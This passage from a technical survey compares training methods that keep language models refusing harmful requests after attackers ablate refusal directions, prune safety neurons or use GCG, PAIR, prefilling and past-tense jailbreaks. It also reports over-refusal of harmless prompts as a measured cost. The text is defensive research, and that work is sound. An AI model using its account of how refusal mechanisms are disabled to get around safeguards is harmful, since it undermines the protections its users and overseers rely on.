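| SAS neurons removed | 63.90 | 22.36 | 22.68 | 0.32 |
| Both removed | 70.61 | 23.64 | 21.09 | 3.51 |
| ARC accuracy | 57.59 | 57.34 | 57.34 | 64.25 |

They conclude that the gain comes from combining mined failures with locking. The full method is clearly better than either partial version. But how much credit each part deserves depends on which pairs the partial versions trained on, and the paper does not specify this. There are three possibilities:

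- Static freeze used ordinary safety pairs, and unlocked DPO used mined pairs. Locking alone would then leave 23.64 percent, mining alone 21.09 percent, and the two together 3.51 percent. Each part would deserve substantial credit.
- Both used mined pairs. Every trained version would then include mining, so the test could not measure what mining adds.
- Both used ordinary pairs. The gap between static freeze and full DRAA would then measure the value of mining once the route is locked, but no comparison would isolate the value of locking when the data is mined.

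The main results fit the first possibility best. In the same model, ordinary preference training left an attack success rate of 45 percent, more than twice the rate for unlocked DPO, so unlocked DPO probably used different data. SafeNeuron, which locks neurons but doesn't mine failures, left a rate of 17 percent, fairly close to static freeze. This evidence is weak because the figures for both methods probably come from another paper's experiments.

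The ARC scores suggest that the versions also differed in some other way. Full DRAA scored almost 7 points higher than every other version, although Li and colleagues describe the scores as stable. Neither locking refusal neurons nor training on refusals should make a model that much better at science questions. The full version may have been trained on different data, trained for longer or tested under different conditions, and any of these could also have affected its resistance to attack.

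Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on refusals and harmless answers, without mined failures or preference pairs. Under an attack of the same size, plain fine-tuning and two partial versions of their method left 21 to 38 harmful answers, compared with 26 for DRAA. The comparison isn't exact, because they trained about three quarters of the model's parameters, whereas DRAA trains small adapters. Still, a good set of refusals and enough training might achieve most of what DRAA does in this model.

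A comparison by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko shows, however, that extra safety training doesn't always help much against pruning. They pruned Gemma-2-2B with TwinBreak in five rounds and scored the most harmful answer to each prompt from 0 to 1. The average was 0.71 without a defence and 0.62 after W-DOOR, an earlier defence based on fine-tuning. Their own method, which switches off safety neurons during training, reduced it to 0.23, though the two defences also differ in other ways.

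Comparing four versions of one model would settle the question for DRAA. Two would be trained on mined pairs, and two on the same prompts with harmful answers from another source. The route would be locked in one version from each group, and all four would need the same number of training steps. This would also show whether answers written with the route off teach the model more than other harmful answers to the same prompts.

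### Training cost

DRAA takes little computing time beyond the mining. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, locating the refusal route took 0.58 minutes on 1,000 prompts, and training took 12.7 minutes and 18.2 gigabytes of memory. Xie and colleagues' method, which trains far more of the network, took 14.6 minutes and 61.1 gigabytes. After training, Li and colleagues merged the adapters into the weights, so the finished model is the same size as the original and uses the same amount of memory.

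These figures don't include mining, which may well take the longest. The model has to write two answers to every candidate prompt, and the evaluator has to judge both. Xie and colleagues took 7,427 examples from the three collections of harmful requests. If DRAA used them all and each answer had 200 tokens, the model would write about 3 million tokens. At the reported speed of 82 tokens per second, that would take ten hours, although generating many answers in parallel would be much faster.

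A developer also has to repeat the whole process for each new model, because the refusal route and the failures differ between models. Li and colleagues mine for failures only once, before training. The trained model may have a different refusal route with different failures, so a second round of mining could find cases the first missed.

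## Training while parts of the refusal mechanism are switched off

DRAA switches the refusal route off to collect harmful answers, then switches it back on before training. Many related methods instead keep part of the refusal mechanism switched off during training. The developer trains the damaged model to refuse ordinary harmful prompts, then restores the missing part. These methods do not search for prompts on which the model fails.

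### How this differs from training on failure pairs

Most of these methods use supervised fine-tuning with one change. If $D$ is the damage to the network, the loss for a harmful prompt $x$ and a refusal $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x; D)$$

The table compares this with DRAA.

| | Failure pairs (DRAA) | Training under damage |
|---|---|---|
| When the mechanism is off | While the model writes the rejected answers | While the model trains |
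| Harmful prompts used | Only those the model stops refusing | All of them |
| Judge needed to select prompts | Yes | No |
| Answers in the loss | A refusal and a harmful answer | Usually a refusal only |

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko are an exception to the last row because they train on pairs of answers while safety neurons are switched off. The essential differences are therefore the timing of the damage and the lack of selection.

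The loss partly makes up for skipping the selection, because it gives failures more weight. It is 0.01 when the damaged model still gives the refusal a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. However, the developer never sees which harmful answers the damaged model would have written, and the loss has no term that makes those answers less probable.

Switching off part of the refusal mechanism during training helps because a model that already refuses learns little from more examples of refusal. Suppose the probability of refusal is $\sigma(a+b)$, where $a$ is the strength of the old mechanism and $b$ that of a possible backup. With $a=4$ and $b=0$, the model refuses 98 percent of the time, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $b$ has magnitude 0.018. With the old mechanism switched off ($a=0$), the model refuses half the time and the magnitude rises to 0.5, about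 28 times as large, so training strengthens the backup much faster.

DRAA gets a strong gradient in another way, because its DPO loss starts at the same value however reliably the model refuses. But the model's existing refusal mechanism stays active during training, so some of the training can go into strengthening it.

Restoring the old mechanism after training can cause over-refusal, since both it and the new backup now push the model toward refusing. In the same example, a harmless question that sounds dangerous might have $a=-1$, which gives a 27 percent chance of refusal. If the backup adds 1.5, the chance rises to 62 percent. To limit this effect, most of the methods also train on harmless prompts with helpful answers.

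### Removing one refusal direction

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is an earlier and more general way to train a model under internal damage. It searches for a change to the activations that would make the model comply, then trains the weights to withstand that change. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, describe the aim of such training as a contest between two optimisations:

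$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid H_x + \delta)}{p_\theta(y_c \mid H_x + \delta)}\right]$$

- $H_x$ is the model's activations on a harmful prompt, and $\delta$ is a change of limited size.
- $y_r$ is a refusal and $y_c$ a compliant answer.
- The inner search looks for the change that favours the compliant answer most. The outer one adjusts the weights to favour the refusal anyway.

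Because of the inner search, each weight update in LAT takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with one of each in ordinary fine-tuning.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) skips the search and removes the refusal direction instead, on the assumption that this is close to the worst change an attacker could make. To test this, Yu, Do and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length. Refusal directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. But random vectors are a weak comparison in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the test doesn't show that the refusal direction is close to the worst case. Their other experiment is more convincing. When they reset the refusal direction to the value it usually has for plain harmful requests, four kinds of jailbreak almost stopped working in three models.

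ReFAT's loss on harmful prompts is

$$\mathcal{L}_{r} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,p \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x; H - R) + (1-p)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x; H)\,\right]$$

where $H$ is the intact activations, $H-R$ is the activations with the refusal direction removed at every layer, and $p$ is the probability of removal. A second loss trains the intact model on helpful answers to harmless prompts. Since training changes the activations, ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

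The table gives attack success in percent. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request until the attack succeeds. Plain refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but never removes the direction.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
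| Plain refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 |
| Plain refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 |
| Plain refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 |
| ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 |

The comparison with plain refusal training isolates the effect of removing the refusal direction during training, which is large in all three models. ReFAT also protects against prompt attacks that were not used in its training. LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG in Llama but offered little protection when an attacker removed the refusal direction. ReFAT needs only about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update.

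ReFAT hardly changed over-refusal on XSTest. The Llama version answered 97.6 percent of the harmless prompts, compared with 97.2 percent for the original model. However, the training data included 150 other prompts from XSTest, so this is an easy test.

Some GCG attacks still worked by pushing the model into Italian or slangy English. Yu, Do and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction doesn't cover such language well because they computed it from standard English instructions. A more varied set of instructions might help.

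### Removing the direction at random layers and tokens

ReFAT removes the direction everywhere or not at all. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, remove it in random places. Their method, DeepRefusal, picks each layer with probability $p$ and then each token in that layer with probability $p$:

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\left(\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h_t^{(l)}\right)$$

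$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With the default of $p=0.5$, the method removes the direction from a given token at about a quarter of the layers.

Removing the refusal direction at only some layers teaches the model a somewhat different skill from removing it at every layer. If training removes the direction at layer 10 but allows it at layer 11, the model can learn to write it again there, and so may repair the old refusal signal instead of developing another one.

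DeepRefusal also trains against prefilling, an attack that supplies the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. For some training examples, the method inserts the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trains the model to refuse from there. With $\tilde{y}_{<k}$ for the inserted tokens and $h'$ for the damaged activations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<k}; h')\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x; h')\right]$$

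with $\alpha = 0.2$. The second term covers ordinary refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts.

In Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction from 92.5 to 0.2 percent. Training on the same data, including the inserted harmful openings, but without removing the direction during training, reduced it only to 77.7 percent. Xie, Zhang and colleagues report a reduction in attack success of about 95 percent across all models and attacks, but two results were much weaker. Removing the direction still worked 36.9 percent of the time in Llama-2-7B. In Mistral-7B, CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, succeeded 73.5 percent of the time, down from 86.5 percent.

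The next table shows how the amount of damage affected Llama-3-8B, in percent.

| $p$ | Attack success, direction removed | Attack success, GCG | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 34.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Resistance to GCG improved gradually as $p$ increased, but resistance to removal of the refusal direction appeared suddenly between $p=0.3$ and $p=0.5$. The model's ability to restore the direction during training would explain this pattern. At $p=0.3$, the direction is missing at only about 9 percent of layers for each token, so the model can usually restore it, but it can't do so when an attacker removes the direction at every layer. Raising $p$ above 0.5 added little safety and caused much more over-refusal.

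DeepRefusal and ReFAT provide conflicting evidence on whether to recompute the refusal direction during training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that recomputed directions were unstable, and attacks that removed the direction still succeeded 75.8 percent of the time against a version of DeepRefusal that used them. ReFAT also recomputes the direction, but Yu, Do and colleagues report a success rate of 10.4 percent for such attacks. Something else may have gone wrong in the DeepRefusal experiment, because prefilling attacks succeeded against the same version 76.2 percent of the time, almost as often as against a version with no prefilling training. However, Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

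Differences in testing add to the uncertainty. For Llama-3-8B trained with LAT, the three papers report attack success rates of 45, 51.5 and 91 percent after removing a difference-in-means direction. Their prompts, judges and removal procedures differ, so a gap of 10 or 20 points between methods in separate papers is weak evidence that one method is more robust.

### Removing every direction found so far

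A model trained without one refusal direction may come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong therefore look for the new direction, remove it as well, and train again. Their fail-closed method repeats five steps until it has found ten directions:

1. Find a refusal direction in the current model. The search starts from the difference in means and uses gradient descent to find a direction that does better on the addition and ablation tests.
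2. Add the direction to the list of those found earlier.
3. Construct an operation that removes every direction on the list from the activations.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts while this operation runs at every layer and token. On harmless prompts, leave the activations intact and train the model to stay close to the original.
5. Save the model and start again from it.

Removing several directions takes some care, because subtracting them one after another can bring an earlier one back. Take the activation (3, 4, 5) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the first leaves (0, 4, 5). Removing the second from that leaves (−1.92, 1.44, 5), which again contains some of the first. Coalson and Hong avoid this by finding vectors at right angles that span the same space, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and removing those. The result is (0, 0, 5), which contains neither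 direction. In general, if the columns of $Q_k$ are the right-angled vectors for the first $k$ directions,

$$\mathrm{MFA}_k(h) = h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$$

MFA stands for multi-feature ablation. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \mathrm{MFA}_k)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta_0} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)\right]$$

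The first part rewards the model for refusing when all $k$ directions are switched off. In the second part, KL measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\theta_0}$, and is zero if they are identical. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

Each round uses 5,000 harmful prompts, 4,500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 200 harmless prompts from XSTest. The original model writes almost all the target answers. In tests on Gemma2-2B, using answers from other sources nearly doubled attack success, possibly because some of the training went into teaching the model an unfamiliar style.

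The ten rounds produced ten versions of the model, and Coalson and Hong kept the one with the lowest attack success rate on 50 separate prompts. For this selection they used every attack from the main test except GCG, and they crafted the attacks on the original model, which limits overfitting. For the other defences, they used released models or the recommended settings, so the fail-closed models had a small advantage.

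The main test covered five models and six attacks, and the table averages the results over the models. Augmented refusal training teaches a model to recover from a harmful opening. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) resembles LAT but changes the input vectors instead of the later activations. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

| Training | Attack success (%) | XSTest prompts answered (%) | Alpaca prompts answered (%) | MT-Bench |
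|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 28.4 | 92.4 | 98.4 | 6.6 |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1 | 58.8 | 96.8 | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 46.4 | 94.7 | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 59.6 | 94.2 | 5.8 |
| LAT | 2.1 | 61.2 | 94.0 | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6 | 79.6 | 97.5 | 6.3 |

The fail-closed method has the lowest attack success rate, but its lead over LAT is only 0.44 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Its leads over the other three methods are significant. These tests account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs, so even the significant leads might not hold if the models were retrained.

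Its advantage on harmless prompts is clearer. Coalson and Hong report that the fail-closed models answered 88.5 percent of harmless prompts (the average of the two columns in the table), compared with 70.5 to 77.8 percent for the other defences. Almost all of the advantage comes from XSTest. The test used only 50 XSTest prompts, and the training data included others from the same collection. After training, the fail-closed models refused about one XSTest prompt in five, up from one in thirteen before.

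The fail-closed method has a serious gap on Gemma2-9B, where FlipAttack, the word-order attack, succeeded 21.5 percent of the time. FlipAttack never succeeded against the LAT and DeepRefusal versions of that model. The 21.5 percent result accounts for over 40 percent of the fail-closed method's average attack success. The method did best against PAIR, which succeeded at most 4 percent of the time on any model. Against each of the other defences, PAIR succeeded at least 17.5 percent of the time on some model.

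A later test on Granite-4.1-8B shows the same trade-off with DeepRefusal. Attack success fell from 46.0 percent to 0.7 percent with DeepRefusal and to 1.9 percent with the fail-closed method. But the DeepRefusal version answered 64.9 percent of harmless prompts, while the fail-closed version answered 99.8 percent.

Attack success on Gemma2-2B, measured on four of the attacks, fell from 54.8 to 1.2 percent over the first seven rounds, so the last three may be unnecessary. Removing all the earlier directions seems to matter, since attack success on this model was five times as high when Coalson and Hong removed only the latest direction in each round, with similar compliance on harmless prompts. Raising the weight on harmless prompts, $\lambda$, from 0 to 2 increased the share of them that the model answered from 40.8 to 94.5 percent, while attack success rose only from 0.1 to 1.8 percent.

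When Coalson and Hong removed a single direction from the finished models, attack success averaged 2.5 percent for the fail-closed method and 11.8 percent for DeepRefusal, across four models and two ways of finding the direction. Augmented refusal training averaged 12.1 percent, about the same as DeepRefusal, although it never removes a direction during training. One explanation is that some of its models refused almost anything suspicious. The three that resisted removal best answered only 26 to 40 percent of XSTest prompts. Gemma2-9B answered all of them, but attacks on it succeeded 22.5 or 42.5 percent of the time after removal, depending on how the direction was found. Resistance to removal is therefore weak evidence of a backup refusal mechanism unless the model also answers harmless prompts.

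The method doesn't train against prefilling, and the Llama-3-8B version remained very vulnerable to it. When the first 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, attacks succeeded 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time. DeepRefusal, which trains on such openings, reports a 0.4 percent success rate for the same model under its own version of the attack. The other fail-closed models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, resisted prefilling much better, with success rates of no more than 5.5 percent.

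Each training step takes about two forward and two backward passes, roughly a fifth of the compute of a LAT step, but the full method needs ten rounds. Coalson and Hong estimate that using fewer rounds, less data and LoRA together would reduce the method's compute by a factor of about eight. Training Gemma2-2B on a quarter of the data still reduced attack success to 2.2 percent, compared with 1.1 percent when using all the data.

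### Switching off neurons

An attacker can also remove individual neurons, as Li and colleagues did to test DRAA. Distributed safety alignment (DSA), by Xie, Shi and colleagues, trains a model to refuse without the neurons that contribute most to refusal.

DRAA chooses neurons by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts. DSA estimates how much the refusal would suffer without each neuron. If $a$ is a neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}_{ref}$ the loss on a refusal, setting the activation to zero changes the loss by approximately

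$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{ref} \approx -a\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{ref}}{\partial a}$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2. If the gradient is −0.3, removing the neuron should raise the loss by 0.6, so it supports refusal. If the gradient is 0.3, removal should lower the loss by 0.6, so the neuron works against refusal. DSA averages the positive changes over tokens and prompts:

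$$S_i = \operatorname{mean}_{n}\,\operatorname{mean}_{t}\,\max\left(0,\ \Delta_i(n,t)\right)$$

where $\Delta_i(n,t)$ is the estimated change in the loss from removing neuron $i$ at token $t$ of prompt $n$. Because the method replaces negative values with zero before averaging, a neuron that adds 0.6 at one token and subtracts 0.6 at another still scores 0.3.

The score is closer to a causal measure than DRAA's scores are, and it takes far less computation than removing each neuron in turn. However, it can miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons is enough for refusal, removing one changes little, so both may get low scores.

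DSA switches off the 8,000 neurons with the highest scores, about 1.5 percent of the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, and keeps them off throughout training. To prevent refusal from moving to another small group of neurons, it also applies dropout, switching off a random 15 percent of the remaining neurons at each token. It divides the surviving activations by 0.85 to compensate, so an activation of 1.7 becomes 2.

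The loss combines refusals with helpful answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{safe} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{gen}$$

Both parts run on the damaged model, whereas ReFAT and the fail-closed method leave the model intact on harmless prompts. DSA trains only the MLP weights and restores every neuron afterwards.

Switching a neuron off during training also locks its weights. Its output is zero, so the weights into and out of it receive no gradient, though weight decay, if used, could still shrink them slightly. DSA therefore includes a form of DRAA's locking, and it also prevents training from lowering the loss by strengthening the old neurons through their inputs.

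Xie, Shi and colleagues tested DSA on nine models with the same 313 prompts and two neuron scores that Li and colleagues used for DRAA. Under the attack that combines both scores, models trained with DSA gave between 3 and 37 harmful answers each. DSA cut the number from 279 to 9 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 273 to 3 in Phi-4. Across all nine models, there were 132 harmful answers out of 2,817 with DSA, compared with 223 for DRAA in *Moving the Safety Barrier*, and DSA had the lower number in seven models. Training without mined failures can therefore match or beat a method built on them. However, DSA trains far more parameters than DRAA, so the comparison doesn't show which idea is better.

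Much of DSA's effect may also come from ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, plain fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 279 to between 21 and 38, which is at least 89 percent of DSA's reduction to 9. The combined damage still removed at least half of the remaining failures, but this test covers only one model.

DSA did not harm performance on standard tests. Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 73.6 to 80.7 percent, probably because the harmless training data consisted of reasoning questions.

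DSA worked less well on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images. With unsafe images, it reduced harmful answers under attack only from 243 to 231 out of 313. Even without an attack, the trained model gave 182 harmful answers, down from 283 for the original. Xie, Shi and colleagues note that the final level of safety depends on how well the original model refused.

Other methods vary which neurons are switched off and when. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's Addition by Subtraction switches off the most influential safety neurons first, then gradually adds more until all the neurons it first identified are off. The model keeps some of its old refusal ability while it develops a replacement. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that removing three times as many neurons as were removed from the undefended model still rarely produced a jailbreak. The trained models also resisted removal of a refusal direction,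 although training had switched off only neurons.

Mask2Shield, by Ying and colleagues, switches neurons off only on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, it keeps all the student model's neurons on and trains the student to imitate a teacher model's complete answers. This protects normal behaviour more directly than DSA does, because the finished model also answers with all its neurons on.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) finds its neurons with a linear classifier in each layer. A linear classifier can miss neurons that matter only in combination, so the paper includes an attack that searches for them with a small nonlinear network.

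### Freezing neurons without switching them off

SafeNeuron (2026) is a milder alternative that came before DSA and DRAA. It identifies safety neurons, freezes their weights, and trains the rest of the model on preference pairs. The neurons stay active throughout, but their weights can't change, so the model should have to improve its refusals elsewhere. SafeNeuron also introduced the neuron-removal test that DSA and DRAA adopted.

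SN-Tune (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*) does the reverse by training only the safety neurons. This concentrates the improvement in the neurons that an attacker would remove. The table gives Xie, Shi and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B after such an attack.

| Method | Safety neurons during training | Harmful answers out of 313 |
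|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 279 |
| SN-Tune | The only neurons that train | 273 |
| Ordinary preference training | Train with the rest | 245 |
| SafeNeuron | Frozen but active | 183 |
| DSA | Switched off | 9 |

Most of the gap between SafeNeuron and DSA probably comes from the data and the amount of training, since plain fine-tuning on DSA's data left at most 38 harmful answers in this model without freezing or masking anything. The order of the results would also fit the idea that training away from the old neurons creates a backup.

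Freezing also helped some models much more than others. SafeNeuron did far better than ordinary preference training in Qwen2.5-14B, but performed about the same in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B. SN-Tune made Gemma-7B much worse under attack, raising the number from 62 to 211.

### Suppressing the attention heads that an attack uses

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) makes refusal easier during training, unlike the methods described so far, which make it harder. It suppresses the parts of the network that help a particular jailbreak. Its main example is an attack that rewrites a request in the past tense so that it resembles a question about history.

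To find those parts, they rewrote 100 harmful requests in the past tense, 20 times each, and separated the cases where the past-tense version succeeded from those where the model refused both versions. They then traced which components influenced the answer in each group. A few attention heads did so only when the attack succeeded. Switching these heads off reduced attack success in Llama-3.1-8B from 42 to 29 percent, so they contribute to the failure but don't fully explain it.

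Their method, ASGuard, adjusts the heads more finely. It multiplies each number in a head's output $H_j$ by a learned factor:

$$H_j' = H_j \odot s_j$$

Training first changes only the factors $s_j$, to make the model more likely to refuse the jailbreak prompts. It then freezes the factors and fine-tunes the model on refusals while they are still applied. Finally, it removes the factors, so the heads return to full strength in the finished model.

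It isn't clear why this last stage should work. By the gradient argument above, a model that already refuses because its weak heads are suppressed should have less to learn. Park and colleagues suggest that the scaling discourages the model from using the vulnerable heads and steers it towards more robust refusal. The evidence for the extra stage is mixed. In Llama, attack success was 13 percent with scaling alone and 8 percent after the full method, with almost the same over-refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the full method lowered attack success from 37 to 8 percent but raised over-refusal from 42.6 to 70.5 percent.

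In the full results, all four models have high over-refusal rates. Over-refusal here is the share of prompts a model refuses in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often mistake for harmful ones.

| Model | Past-tense attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 → 8 | 28.9 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 → 8 | 12.9 → 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 → 19 | 70.5 → 88.0 |
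| OLMo-2-7B | 28 → 9 | 43.5 → 69.2 |

Park and colleagues rank ASGuard as the best overall method for three of the four models, using a score that combines attack success with changes in over-refusal and general ability. But the score penalises over-refusal only lightly. On Qwen2.5-7B, ASGuard scored 58.8, while a fine-tuned version that refused 98.5 percent of the harmless prompts scored 58.7.

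## How to tell whether a compensating route exists

Models trained with DRAA, DSA or the fail-closed method still refuse after damage that makes ordinary chat models comply. Their developers attribute this to a compensating route created by training. But other changes to a model could produce the same result, and some would leave it nearly as fragile as before.

### What counts as a compensating route

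A compensating route is a part of the network that can still produce refusal after an attacker disables the original refusal route. It may always operate alongside the original or become active only when the original fails. Because the definition depends on what the part does after the original is disabled, measurements of the intact model can suggest where a compensating route might be but can't establish that one exists.

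The most direct test removes the original route alone, then the suspected backup alone, then both. The table shows how a model would respond to a harmful request if its refusal involved only these two routes.

| What training did | Original removed | Suspected backup removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a compensating route | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Relocated refusal | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
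| Strengthened the original route | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Made refusal depend on both parts | Answers | Answers | Answers |

Removing only the original route can't distinguish a compensating route from relocation, because the model refuses either way. The main attacks on DRAA and DSA recompute the neuron scores on the trained model, which guards against simple relocation to other neurons. But refusal could also have moved to attention heads, which these attacks don't modify, or the new neurons could all feed one shared signal. The second possibility is a concern because both methods' versions of Qwen2.5-7B still answer more than 90 percent of harmful prompts after a single refusal direction is removed.

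The damaged model also has to remain useful. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, write that to demonstrate fail-closed redundancy, a model would have to keep refusing harmful requests without one mechanism while still helping with harmless ones. This requirement excludes models that refuse everything or write gibberish when damaged.

A further requirement is a comparison with the same model before training, because ordinary networks already compensate for some damage.

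### Self-repair in ordinary networks

Self-repair is a change in later parts of a network that offsets damage to an earlier part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport a named player plays. The paper measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the predicted token. Its total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

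For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token than it had in the intact model. Some later MLPs that normally lower that token's score also lowered it less. The compensation was only partial, but the model had not been trained to compensate. It had not been trained with dropout either, which would have exposed it to missing parts during training.

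Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where the logit is the score of the correct next token and $DE$ is the head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

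Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before computing its scores, a language model divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no later layer reacts to the removal, the change in the logit is

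$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

With a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, an original logit of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5, this gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair overall.

The effect also depends on how researchers remove a component. Rushing and Nanda tested one head on the tokens where it mattered most. They found that $S$ shrank every time they set the head's output to zero, but only 91 percent of the time when they replaced it with the head's output on other text. The attacks on DRAA and DSA also set neurons to zero, so these attacks could amplify whatever refusal signal remains.

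Neither study looked at refusal, and self-repair doesn't preserve refusal in most ordinary chat models when an attacker removes their refusal neurons. But because networks can self-repair, increased activity elsewhere after damage is normal and doesn't show that training created a backup. Showing that requires the trained model to recover more refusal than the original does under comparable damage.

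### The guarantee claimed for DRAA

*Moving the Safety Barrier* offers a mathematical argument that DRAA must create a compensating route. It starts from the refusal margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers the safe answer in a failure pair to the harmful one:

$$m = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

Li and colleagues assume that this margin is the sum of a part $m_S$ from the locked refusal route and a part $m_C$ from the rest of the network. They then argue in three steps:

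1. A small enough training step on a failure pair raises $m$, because the DPO loss falls as the margin rises.
2. Locking keeps $m_S$ fixed, so the whole increase must be in $m_C$.
3. Removing the locked route takes away $m_S$ and leaves $m_C$, so the increase survives:

$$\Delta m^{cut} = \Delta m > 0$$

They call this the central compensation guarantee, and they acknowledge that it holds only if the network behaves approximately like such a sum.

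The argument's weak premise is that locking keeps the route's contribution fixed. Training can still change the input to the locked neurons and how later layers use their output. Suppose the route produces a signal $s = 4$ and later layers multiply it by a factor $g$, so the margin is $m = gs$. At first $g$ is 1 and the margin is 4. If training raises $g$ to 2, the margin rises to 8, although no locked weight has changed. If an attacker removes the route, $s$ becomes 0 and the margin falls to 0, just as it would have before training.

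Gradient descent may even favour this kind of learning. Suppose the network can also learn a separate refusal signal $c$, which starts at 0, so that $m = gs + c$. Because $s$ is 4, a small increase in $g$ raises the margin four times as much as the same increase in $c$. One step up the gradient of the margin, with a step size of 0.1, therefore raises $g$ from 1 to 1.4 but $c$ only from 0 to 0.1. The margin rises from 4 to 5.7, but only 0.1 of that 1.7 increase remains if the route is removed. If the route were switched off during training, $s$ would be 0, so changing $g$ would have no effect and training would change only $c$.

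DRAA could learn this way because its route stays active during training, whereas DSA and the fail-closed method leave no such signal to amplify. We can't tell from the toy model how much of DRAA's learning is amplification, since a real network has far more ways to raise the margin.

Even if the assumption held, the guarantee would cover only the direction in which the margin changes, not the size of the change. Removing the route might raise the margin from −6 to −5, and the model would still prefer the harmful answer. The margin also compares only two answers, and the model could give a different harmful one after the removal. The case for a compensating route therefore has to rest on DRAA's neuron-removal experiments, which suggest that much of its learning survives.

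### Removing the suspected backup as well

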